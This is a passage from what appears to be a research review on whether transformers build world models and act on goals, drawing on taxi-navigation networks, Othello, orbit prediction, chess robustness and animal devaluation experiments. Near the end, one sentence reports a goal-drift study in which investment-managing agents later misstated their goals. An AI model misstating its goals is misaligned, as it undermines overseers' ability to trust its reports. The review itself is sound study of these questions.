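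Beckmann and colleagues examined the large random-walk network, which has 48 layers and a 1,600-dimensional residual stream. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from many rides that reached it and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. They identified the current intersection in new rides by finding the one whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections.

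Vafa and colleagues' probe had already been 99% accurate, so the important new evidence came from interventions. In one, a taxi is at intersection X, one move from its destination. Another intersection, T, is also one move away but requires a different move. The researchers subtracted the direction for X from the activations and added the direction for T. The network then chose the move that leads from T to the destination in 93.0% of 200 scenes. It did so in 8.0% of scenes when the researchers used directions for random intersections, and never without an edit.

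This shows that the network uses its record of the current intersection. A set of detectors could pass the same test, so the researchers also tested whether the network represents the streets between intersections. They added the direction for one intersection to otherwise averaged activations, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. This is the same kind of edit as the one from room A to room D, but for a city. Across 8,934 streets, the correct next intersection ranked first among 4,516 candidates in 76.6% of cases and in the top five in 93.3%.

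For a second street test, they trained one linear probe for each of the eight moves to predict where that move would lead. On intersections held out of training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, including for moves the taxi didn't take. With shuffled targets, accuracy was 0.03%. A stricter baseline would use geography alone, by moving a typical distance in the given direction and picking the nearest intersection. Manhattan's grid is regular enough that this could often work. The steering test is harder to explain this way, because in that test the network itself produced the next intersection.

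The network also seems to compute the taxi's current position from earlier positions instead of working it out from scratch. Beckmann and colleagues removed the information about earlier positions on rides of 27 to 34 moves. Accuracy in decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%, but keeping the last six positions restored it to 91.7%. Removing the directions for past moves left it at 99.0%. This is evidence against Vafa's description of a map rebuilt at every turn, but it doesn't show how the network computed the earlier positions. With 18 layers for about 30 moves, some layers must combine several moves at once, as in the models that tracked rearranged objects.

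To reach a destination, the network uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circular pattern in its activations that gives the direction from the current intersection to the destination. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi's path over up to 12 moves deviated from that bearing by a median of 18.1°. After they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but only 23% of rides to destinations 18 to 32 moves away arrived, down from 94%. Removing a random plane of the same size had no effect.

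### How overlapping directions cause wrong turns

If the network has the map, something else must explain the impossible streets, and Beckmann and colleagues attribute them to superposition. The 4,516 intersection directions lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to one another. The angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48.1°, a cosine $c$ of about 0.67.

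Suppose the network writes the true position with strength $w$. A reading along the true direction gives $w$, while a reading along the neighbouring one gives $cw$ even though the taxi isn't there. The wrong intersection becomes the more active of the two if noise adds more than

$$(1-c)\,w$$

to the difference between the readings. When $w$ is 360, the median in cases where the network slipped but recovered, this margin is about 120. At 171, the median in the most severely disrupted cases, it is only about 57. Noise along a typical direction was about 56 even in the milder cases, and thousands of other intersections also compete.

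Many of these slips are harmless because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar directions, so the network is most likely to confuse places where the same moves are legal. The recent positions can then help it recover the correct intersection. Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement affordance packing. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to the average for intersections with the same exits than to the average for any other set of exits. If the position signal weakens further, the network can mistake the current intersection for one with different exits and predict a street that isn't there.

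The signal weakens most when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves but is still at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations make up 0.1% of all situations in ordinary training rides, but 5.4% in the rides used to draw the map, where they account for 57% of the departures from the street grid. The network tends to get into them because it imitates random walks, and its routes can be several times longer than necessary. Repeated detours also lead to them by pushing the taxi away from its destination.

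To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the true intersection after every move. The last column shows the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that this closed.

| Test | Original score | With reinforced position | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Success with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
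| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The detours here used the least likely legal moves, for which Vafa and colleagues had reported 51% from a much smaller sample. The improvement shows that later layers can use a clear position signal well. The opposite edit also supports this. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a wrong intersection, the network chose a move that was illegal at the true intersection but legal at the wrong one in up to 48% of cases.

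The compression score is also an unreliable measure of whether the network recognises a shared location. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection. When they kept pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination, compression fell from 0.983 for nearby destinations to 0.167 for the most distant, as the continuations became longer and contained more illegal moves. The score can also be misleadingly high, because the network can make the same mistakes after both routes. Early in the training of a smaller network, it was 0.404 when only 1.8% of routes stayed on real streets.

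### What the earlier verdict still gets right

With reinforcement, 28% of detour rides still fail, even though the researchers supplied the correct position after every move. The added signal may have been too weak to overcome the noise, the compass may have failed, or the network may have stopped in the wrong place, as it did in 10.7% of detour rides without reinforcement. The map could be sound in all of these cases, but superposition in the position signal doesn't yet explain most of the detour failures.

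The reply's results show that the 2024 verdict was roughly right about the other two networks. In the random-walk network, 99.6% of intersections met the reply's standard, but only 12.7% did in the shortest-route network and 17.1% in the noisy one. These figures understate how much the networks encode, because they depend on averaged directions. A trained probe read the shortest-route network's position with 92.3% accuracy. But position edits redirected the next move in only 26.8% of scenes in the shortest-route network and 31.5% in the noisy one, compared with 82% to 87% in networks trained on random walks. The street probes were right only 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively.

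The difference seems to arise because a random walk can take any exit from any intersection, so predicting it well requires knowing all the exits. The amount of training doesn't explain it. The noisy-route network has the same architecture as the large random-walk network and processed more tokens (about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion), though in five passes over a smaller set of routes.

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on four-by-four grids whose squares had new random names in every sequence. They erased the activations for all past directions at different layers and had the networks complete loops. The network trained on random walks failed on longer loops when the activations were erased in the early layers, but was always right when they were erased from layer 8 onwards. By then, it had apparently combined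 the moves into a position. Networks trained to find shortest paths relied on the directions throughout. One of them, after further training with random walks as context, handled new grids better but still depended on the directions. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the shortest-path networks were scored only on the final path and the other network on the whole walk.

In the large random-walk network, a linear readout of the intersection directions predicts latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues also say explicitly that they haven't shown that the network uses these coordinates. The compass must get its bearing from somewhere, and the coordinates are an obvious candidate, but showing this would require an edit.

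### Training a network to predict its next state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, tried to encourage a better map by changing the training task. During training, a small second network receives the transformer's final activations $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$, and predicts the next activations:

$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = p(h_t, x_{t+1}).$$

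Besides the usual token-prediction loss, training penalises the distance between $\hat{h}_{t+1}$ and the actual $h_{t+1}$, and any difference between the token predictions they produce. The second network is needed only during training. In the four rooms, these penalties would reward activations in which "in room A" and "east" are enough to predict "in room B".

Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, $h_t$ must contain everything in the history that helps predict the future, because you can read the next token from $h_t$, compute $h_{t+1}$, read the following token, and so on. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a map. A complete list of past moves also contains everything relevant and is easy to update, but it differs between two routes to the same place.

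The experiments suggest a modest gain. Teoh and colleagues trained smaller networks on the random walks for six passes through the data, because one pass had not been enough. Adding the task of predicting the next state raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. It also raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95% when random detours replaced 75% of moves. A network trained to predict several tokens ahead also produced 95% valid routes with detours, with a compression score of 0.64, so predicting the next state isn't the only way to make routes more robust.

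Beckmann and colleagues tested two of these networks. Street probes were right 94.8% of the time in the network trained to predict its next state, compared with 81.9% in the one trained only on next tokens. But the next-state network did worse on the steering test, with the correct next intersection among the top five in 17.5% of cases, compared with 39.7% for the next-token network. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the test's artificial prompt, which has a single earlier position, suits the smaller networks badly. They treat success on the test as sufficient but not necessary evidence of streets. That is reasonable, but the evidence for streets in the smaller networks then comes mainly from decoding.

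### Scores on the six criteria

| Criterion | Shortest and noisy shortest routes | Large random-walk network | Small random-walk networks (next-token and next-latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Weak: street probes right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time | Good: 89.2% | Good: 81.9% and 94.8% |
| Dynamics | Weak: next street rarely follows from an edited position | Good for single steps, unreliable late in long rides | Mixed: probes succeed, steering mostly fails |
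| Use | Partial: compass works, most position edits fail | Good for position, untested for single streets | Good for position, untested for single streets |
| Decoupling | Weak: routes without a reliable position state | Partial: tracks position on its own routes | Partial: as in the large network, with fewer slips |
| Recombination | Limited: new pairs of places, but no recovery from frequent detours | Good for new pairs, partial with detours | Good for new pairs, somewhat better with detours |
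| Re-use | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The score for decoupling reflects how the networks write a route from only an origin and a destination, with no outside confirmation that their moves were possible. The random-walk networks can still keep track of the taxi's position as they go, but this doesn't show that they can try out several routes before choosing one.

Beckmann and colleagues consider the position edits evidence of use, which they call exploitation. The edits show that success depends on having the right position, but they change a state rather than a relation. The missing test is to change where "north" leads from one intersection and check whether only the routes through that street change.

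### Having a world model or modelling the world

Beckmann and colleagues propose that researchers study a transformer's world modelling instead of asking whether it has a world model. By this they mean finding out which parts of the domain the network represents, which processes use those representations, and under what conditions those processes work together.

The results are a good argument against a single yes-or-no verdict, because the abilities measured don't always occur together. The shortest-route network has a working compass but hardly any usable map. The small networks and the large one have about equally good maps, but the small ones navigate better because they lose their place less often. During the training of one small network, the directions for 98% of intersections already gave the right exits when only 21.8% of intersections could be decoded reliably.

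A claim about many separate abilities risks becoming hard to refute, because a defender could attribute any wrong turn to localisation and still maintain that the model has a map. Beckmann and colleagues largely avoid this, since they predict particular moves from their edits and the same tests give poor results on two of the five networks. Other researchers would need to be as specific. The method also requires the true map for comparison. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) measures compression inside a network by the overlap between active neurons, but this also requires knowing which histories lead to the same state.

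Asking whether a model has a world model, yes or no, is still useful if we specify a particular ability and a range of conditions. The large random-walk network has a map of Manhattan's intersections and most of its streets, and it uses its position on that map to choose legal moves. There is still good reason not to rely on it for directions when there are roadworks throughout the city.

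## Testing transfer to new tasks and situations

None of the experiments on the taxi networks tested whether the networks could use what they had learned for a different task. They may have a map that works only for choosing the next turn. One way to check is to teach them a second task about the same streets, which should be easier to learn if the map is re-usable. Similarly, rats that had explored a maze without food made far fewer errors once food appeared.

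### A second task in the four rooms

Suppose some rooms have a lamp on, and both systems must learn to report whether the walker is in one of them. We give each system one labelled walk ending in each room. These four examples are enough for the position system, because every other walk leads to one of the same four values. The pattern system has labelled examples for only four of its fifteen detectors and has to guess for the other eleven, so it is right about 63% of the time on walks of up to three moves. With an example for every detector, it would be right on all of those walks too, so the systems differ only when examples are scarce or walks are longer.

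Neither quick learning nor failure is conclusive on its own:

| Result | Another possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The network learns the second task quickly | It had already memorised the answers | Use random labels, or material newer than the training data |
| | It learns any task quickly | Compare it with a network trained on walks through a different building |
| | It learned a second set of heuristics | Test it on long or unfamiliar walks |
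| The network fails | It has the map, but the new task doesn't draw on it | Train a readout without changing the network |
| | The extra training erased the map | Probe for the map again afterwards |
| | It models the domain in other terms | Try a task that suits those terms |
| It succeeds only by writing out its steps | The map is in the text | Edit the written map |

Memorised answers are hardest to rule out in language models because companies rarely publish their training data. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, recommend using a model with fixed, published weights and testing it only on documents that appeared later. They also cite a model that could reliably compute (9/5)x + 32 but not (7/5)x + 31. The first formula is common in text because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

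Even a network that passes all these checks might use separate states for each task. To show that it uses the same states for both tasks, we would have to edit its state for the current room and find that its legal moves and its answer about the lamp both change to match the new room.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a test of this kind, which they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way when the examples would allow several. Despite the name, the method reads nothing from activations. For a domain with a finite number of states, the researchers give every state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 labelled sequences, and collect its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If $s_i$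 is the true state after sequence $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted label, the two scores are

$$R = P(\hat y_i = \hat y_j \mid s_i = s_j), \qquad D = 1 - P(\hat y_i = \hat y_j \mid s_i \neq s_j).$$

$R$ is high if sequences that end in the same state get the same label, and $D$ is high if sequences that end in different states often get different labels. A network that gave every sequence the same label would have a perfect $R$ and a $D$ of zero. The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

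The study tested five kinds of network on Othello. The trained transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for $R$ and 0.62 for $D$. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned on the same labels, scored 0.71 and 0.84. This comparison is weaker evidence against a world model than it appears from the scores, because even an untrained network may give similar activations to games that reach the same position. Discs never leave an Othello board, so such games must contain the same moves in a different order.

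Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. Their own transfer results make this hard to accept. They also trained the networks to answer three questions about the board, and the transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves did much better than the untrained one:

| New task | Untrained transformer | Pretrained transformer |
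|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Random labels may be a poor fit for how the network stores the board, because they are unrelated to what is on each square. If the network represents 64 squares, the similarity between two boards doesn't help it predict their labels. It could fit the 100 examples just as well from the order of the moves, if its activations also contain that order. Counting discs, by contrast, uses the squares directly. The gains don't prove that representing the board helped, since pretraining on any Othello-like game might have made learning faster. A network pretrained on a variant with a different flipping rule would be a good control.

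The paper also reports that networks with better probe scores transferred better, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but it omits the signs. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from the published scores gives the same sizes, but all are negative, so networks with a higher combined score, $R/(1-D)$, tended to be less accurate on all three tasks. One untrained network accounts for much of the negative correlation, but the correlations stay negative without it. So there is no good evidence yet that the combined score predicts transfer.

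To find out what the networks use if not the whole board, Vafa and colleagues split $D$ by whether two different boards allow the same next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, the boards it got wrong often still had the right set of legal moves. They suggest that the network recovers just enough of the board to work out which moves are legal.

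A network with a complete map could also produce these scores. The large taxi network placed intersections with the same exits close together but still represented nearly all of them separately. With only a few examples to learn from, such a network would tend to confuse the states it represents close together first.

### Planets without Newton

The paper's main experiment concerns orbits. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force

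$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its star, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences, each listing the positions of a star and up to ten planets over time. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. But when they fine-tuned it on simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities, it often gave different answers for planets in nearly the same physical state.

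They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. Given the true forces at 1% of the positions in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits the data, to find the law behind the predicted forces. The search found a different, incorrect law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. A simple method given the true physical state recovered Newton's law from every sample, so neither the examples nor the search caused the failure.

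The researchers say the transformer extrapolates as if it had built a different law for each sample. However, a formula search would also return five different formulas if the predictions were too noisy for any short formula to fit. The experiment shows that the fine-tuned network's predicted forces don't follow Newton's law, but it is weaker evidence that they follow any law at all.

### Fine-tuning can erase knowledge or add it

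Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed what the experiment was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbits test but left the transformer's weights unchanged and trained only a linear readout of the force. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91. The correlation was 0.65 when they fine-tuned only the last layer and 0.05 when they fine-tuned the whole network. Full fine-tuning also made the planet's speed and distance harder to read from the deeper layers.

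A formula fitted to the frozen readout contained a $1/r^2$ term, plus a remainder that depended on the distance and the star's mass. That is closer to Newton's law than any of the five earlier laws, but it still isn't the product of the masses divided by the squared distance. The baseline was also weak. A linear readout of the raw positions had a correlation of 0.45, but a nonlinear one might do much better, because the positions already determine the distance. An untrained transformer would be a fairer comparison.

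Internò and colleagues attribute the failure to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so the network could discard information that was no longer useful. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system, but it fits the failure of the larger version less well, because Vafa and colleagues drew the star's mass there from a range of 0.5 to 5.

Researchers can also make the opposite error and credit a network with knowledge it gained during the test. Internò and colleagues studied networks that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova. A frozen readout of the gas's internal energy had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values, but full fine-tuning taught the networks this second task and raised the correlation to 0.71. A researcher who fine-tunes a network should therefore also report a frozen readout and the score of a network with the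 same architecture that starts from random weights.

### How later networks came to represent force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) changed the original training instead of the test. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the transformer had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, as the best linear readout of position from the token vectors had an $R^2$ of 0.86.

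Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. With only two, the $R^2$ fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse and rose to 0.999 for the force.

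The reason for using two positions is that Newton's law needs no more. Over a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the planet's position and $\mathbf{a}$ its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. To predict well from two positions, a network has to add something close to the acceleration, so it would be surprising if a probe didn't find the force. Liu and colleagues also fixed the star's mass and didn't test whether their networks could re-use the force in another task.

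Their result still changes how we should interpret the original failure. The networks with long contexts predicted orbits more accurately than those with short ones, apparently by fitting ellipses. A network that fits ellipses has a model of the orbit, but a test on forces checks for a different model. The network might do much better if tested on the planet's greatest distance from the star.

### The same task in unfamiliar situations

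A researcher can also keep the task and change the situation. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers on chess games, using six datasets and four training methods. Those trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games. An adversary program then played White against each transformer. At each turn, it chose the legal move after which the transformer gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. All 24 made at least one illegal reply, which proves that none of them always follows the rules.

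Among the most robust was a network trained on 16 million human games. From familiar openings, the adversary forced an illegal move in just under 40% of games. Starting from random legal openings made the network much less reliable, even against an opponent that moved at random:

| Opening | Adversary succeeds | Random opponent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 familiar moves | just under 40% | 11% |
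| 20 random moves | 67% | 24% |
| 40 random moves | 79% | 36% |
| 60 random moves | 86% | 50% |

Human players mostly reach sensible positions, so heuristics that cover those positions would produce this decline. A noisy map of the board could as well, if the network tracked the pieces less accurately in unfamiliar positions. Many of the networks also became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules of chess don't depend on the move number.

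Balogh and Jelasity tested whether errors in the network's internal board caused the illegal moves. A second adversary chose moves that made a linear board probe as inaccurate as possible, and it was much less effective. In the networks trained on the largest datasets, 81% to 98% of the illegal moves it provoked were also illegal on the decoded board. They conclude that the decoded board has little causal role in most of the networks. But they probed the last layer, where a network may already have turned the board into scores for moves. Editing earlier layers would be a better test of the board's causal role. If those layers do use the board, many of these failures must arise in the steps between representing the board and choosing a move.

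Whether a network is trained to explore or to reach goals also affects how well it handles new situations. Baumgartner and colleagues trained networks on four-by-four grids and tested them on five-by-five grids. The network trained on random walks predicted the next step with 98.3% accuracy. A network trained to find shortest paths after a full tour of the grid solved all of its usual problems but only 3.6% of routes from one edge of the larger grid to the other. Further training with random walks as context raised this to 78%, but the network averaged 42% over all routes, and 17% on six-by-six grids.

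The 98.3% is less impressive than it looks, because the network can always make a legal move by reversing its last step. It did favour reversing at first. Its accuracy was perfect after two or three steps, fell to 71% at around eleven, and rose above 96% after thirty, by which time it hardly favoured reversing at all. This suggests that it relied on a heuristic until it had enough information for a map. Its ability to complete a tour of the whole grid by returning to the start is better evidence of a map. A fair comparison of exploration and goal training would teach both networks the same new task and count how many examples each needed.

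### Maps in general language models

Early tests of general language models looked only at their answers. In 2023 Ida Momennejad and colleagues used a method called CogEval to test such models for cognitive maps. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) cites their study under a title that ends with "No emergent planning". *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023) had GPT-4 follow directions around square and ring-shaped layouts. GPT-4 was generally more accurate when it learned the layout one step at a time than when the prompt described all of it first. The full description contained everything GPT-4 needed, so its errors in that case may have come from how it processed the description.

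Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 observations of a planet's position, with the strength of the force given for ten of them, and had to predict the strength for the rest. Most of the results were poor. The models' training data almost certainly included Newton's law, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have learned the law and failed to recognise that it applied. All three are well behind today's models, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

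Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, came closer to a proper test of re-use. They invented a city 100 km across with 1,024 places, and trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences giving the distance and direction between pairs of places. After training on 80% of the pairs, its average error on the rest was below 1%. With only 40% of the pairs, the error in distance was still only 2.6%. Stored answers can't explain this, because the test pairs were new. However, the large amount of training data made the task easier. Even 40% of the pairs is about 210,000 pairs, each with a distance and a direction, and two coordinates per place are enough to determine them all.

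For the second task, the researchers trained the model to describe shortest routes, but left 200 of the places out of every route. They compared it with a model that had the same training on routes but had never learned the layout. Both then had to describe routes between the missing places:

| Measure | Routes only | Layout, then routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in starting point | 49 km | 5 km |
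| Average error in destination | 50 km | 10 km |
| Similarity of overall direction (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Exact shortest routes | 0% | 0% |

Two random points in such a city are about 52 km apart on average, so the model without the layout was close to guessing. The other model had carried over some knowledge of where the places were. The control had the same training on routes, so faster learning in general is unlikely to explain a difference this large. But the re-use was only approximate, since the model never produced an exact shortest route. When the training routes included the missing places, but never a route from one missing place to another, the model found the exact route 84% of the time. Xia and colleagues also report that it recovered poorly when they disturbed its routes.

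They didn't test whether both tasks draw on the same states. One could edit the model's internal representation of a place's location, then ask for the distance and the route to it from another place. If the model uses one map for both tasks, the edit should change the distance and the end of the route consistently.

### Maps in the written text

A language model can also write out a map as part of its reasoning. *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) trained models to write out a map of a grid before giving a path. These models could then solve larger grids than any in training, while models trained on ordinary step-by-step reasoning could not. None of the general models in the study could use the method from a prompt alone, even with four examples.

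This is a real ability, and for many practical purposes it doesn't matter whether the map is in the text or in the activations. But it doesn't show that the model ever represents the whole grid internally, because the model could copy each line of the map correctly and search it one step at a time. Testing the model without written reasoning would show how much it can do unaided, but it might fail only because the search takes more steps than the network has layers.

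Editing the text is more informative. Suppose a model correctly writes that the door between B and C is open, and a researcher changes "open" to "shut" before the model continues. If the model then plans a route from B to C through A and D, it is using the written map. If it still goes straight from B to C, it is probably relying on something else, such as the original description in the prompt or a map in its activations. The researcher could then leave the text unchanged and edit the activations for that door.

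## What a claim of goal-directedness requires

A claim that a system is goal-directed requires evidence that it chose its moves because of where they lead. An accurate map doesn't show this, and neither does reliably arriving at the same place. Psychologists had the same problem with rats, because a rat that presses a lever that delivers food may be pressing to get the food or just out of habit when it sees the lever.

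### Testing for a belief and a desire

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that we should explain an animal's action by a goal only if experiments show that the action depends on both a belief that it will bring about some outcome and a desire for that outcome.

*Outcome devaluation* tests for the desire. Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) describes a classic version. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and received another food for free. The researchers then made some rats ill after they ate the lever food and others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, those that had developed an aversion to the lever food pressed less than those that had developed an aversion to the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The lever produced no food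 during this test, so the rats couldn't learn from the test itself that pressing now brought something unpleasant.

*Contingency degradation* tests for the belief that pressing produces food. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes it, the experimenter starts delivering the food whether or not the animal presses. Animals then press less, even though the food is as attractive as before.

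Let $P(o \mid a)$ be the probability that the animal expects of outcome $o$ after action $a$, and let $V(o)$ be the present value of that outcome. A goal-directed system chooses the action with the highest

$$Q(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,V(o).$$

Devaluation lowers $V(o)$. Contingency degradation makes $P(o \mid a)$ the same for pressing and not pressing, so pressing has no advantage. A habit is a stored link between a cue and a response and contains neither quantity, so an animal acting from habit keeps pressing until new experience weakens the link.

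Rats can act habitually or in a goal-directed way. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarises many studies in which responses were sensitive to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. It is harder to induce habits in people through repetition, and de Wit and colleagues failed to do so in five attempts.

An animal that keeps responding after an outcome has been devalued may still want it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers devalued a flavoured drink by letting mice have it freely for 45 minutes. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that such methods can be too weak. Smokers who have just had a cigarette may keep working for more because they know they will want them later. The experimenter should check that the subject turns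 down the devalued outcome when it is free.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an animal has a step-by-step model either. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes an alternative, the successor representation, which stores how often each later state follows the present one and combines this with the states' current values. Suppose there is food in room C, and a walker in A has learned that going east soon leads there. If the food spoils, the walker stops going east, so it passes. Now suppose the food is still good, but we carry the walker to B, where it finds the door to C shut. Back in A, a system with a table of doors would go through D. A successor representation would still rate east as highly as before, because its prediction for A came from earlier walks.

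### A test for a language-model agent

A researcher could give a language-model agent two tools, one that brings copper coins and one that brings silver coins. Each coin is worth two points, and each call deducts one. The researcher trains one copy briefly and an identical copy at length, using rewards and never describing which tool brings which coin. The researcher then tells both copies that copper coins are now worthless. During the test, each copy can call either tool but doesn't see what the calls bring. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* used a similar design with people, who paid a cent for each choice and learned that the container for one type of coin was full.

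| Change | Goal-directed system | Habitual system |
|---|---|---|
| Copper coins become worthless | Stops calling the copper tool but keeps calling the silver one | Keeps calling both |
| Copper coins arrive as often without a call | Stops calling the copper tool | Keeps calling both |
| The agent sees the tools swap coins, then copper becomes worthless | Avoids the tool that now brings copper | Keeps calling both |
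| With copper worthless, an edit changes the predicted coin from copper to silver | Calls the copper tool again | No change |
| The researcher silences the link from cue to response | Little change | Calls stop, or start to follow the coins' values if a weaker goal-directed process was also present |

The announcement mentions the coin and not the tool, so the agent has to supply the connection itself. The free-coin check applies here too.

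Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a similar test to distinguish two theories of compulsive behaviour. They worry that a language model could reproduce the expected result because it has read about habits, so they would give an untrained copy a written description of the training history and see whether it behaves the same way. This control matters more for the claim that training gave the agent its goal than for the claim that the agent is goal-directed at all. An agent that stops making calls because it has inferred from a text that they are no longer rewarded has still acted on the value of an outcome.

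Nobody seems to have run the full test on a language-model agent. Schulz and Scheuber tested the effect of contingency on pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. This shows that contingency affected later learning, but not that the model chose actions for their outcomes.

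*Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, required agents managing an investment portfolio to switch goals. When they later misstated their goal, they almost always described a mixture of the old and new goals. The switch tests whether an agent keeps following its instructions, which it could do without predicting any outcome. Researchers have tested devaluation itself on simpler simulated agents. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, the target moved from one exit of a maze to the other. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps changed course at once, but behaviour became more habitual with longer training.

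### Which criteria carry the weight

A claim that a language model is goal-directed requires less of a world model than one might expect, but it also requires something that none of the six criteria covers.

| Property | Needed for a goal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics over the agent's own actions | Yes | Without them, the agent has no expected outcome to choose by |
| Use | Yes | The prediction has to affect the choice |
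| A separable value for outcomes | Yes | The agent's ranking has to be able to change while its predictions stay the same |
| Decoupling | Partly | The outcome is still in the future when the agent chooses, though perhaps only one step away |
| Structure | Only between actions and outcomes | The rest of the domain may not affect the choice |
| Recombination | No | It determines how well the agent copes with new situations |
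| Re-use | No | It determines how many goals the same predictions can serve |

The formula for $Q(a)$ gives an exact test for a separable value. If a researcher edits only the value of one outcome, then

$$\frac{\partial Q(a)}{\partial V(o)} = P(o \mid a).$$

Suppose the door from A to B sticks, so a walker who tries to go east gets through 70% of the time. Raising the value of B by one point should then raise the appeal of going east by 0.7, without changing the appeal of going south or the predicted positions. This edit is impossible in a system that stores only the strength of each response, because it has no separate value for B.

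An agent can have a goal without a complete map of its world. A stranger who sees a station at the end of a street and walks towards it has a goal but knows only one street. An agent's belief about what its action will do can even be false, as when a rat presses a disconnected lever. Human-like geometry in the agent's representations matters even less. An agent could store the days of the week at right angles to one another and still book the right train, as long as it correctly predicted the result of each booking. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that even simple associations between actions and outcomes can capture decisions based on beliefs and desires. If we required a rich map, we might have to deny goals to the rats the test was designed for.

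Othello-GPT has a rich world model but no goal, since it learned from random legal moves and nothing in its training favoured winning over losing. Chatbots are a harder case. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that chatbots have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether chatbots' behaviour is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it.

In the opposite case, a walker follows only three rules: go east in A, south in B, and east in D. It reaches C from any room in at most two moves. Training with rewards could produce these rules without the system storing where a move leads. The walker will still go to C if C stops being worth reaching. The taxi network's goal compass is less clear, since nobody has shown that the network values one destination above another.

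### A world model recovered from choices

The three rules work for only one target. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach many kinds of goals must have learned how its environment works.

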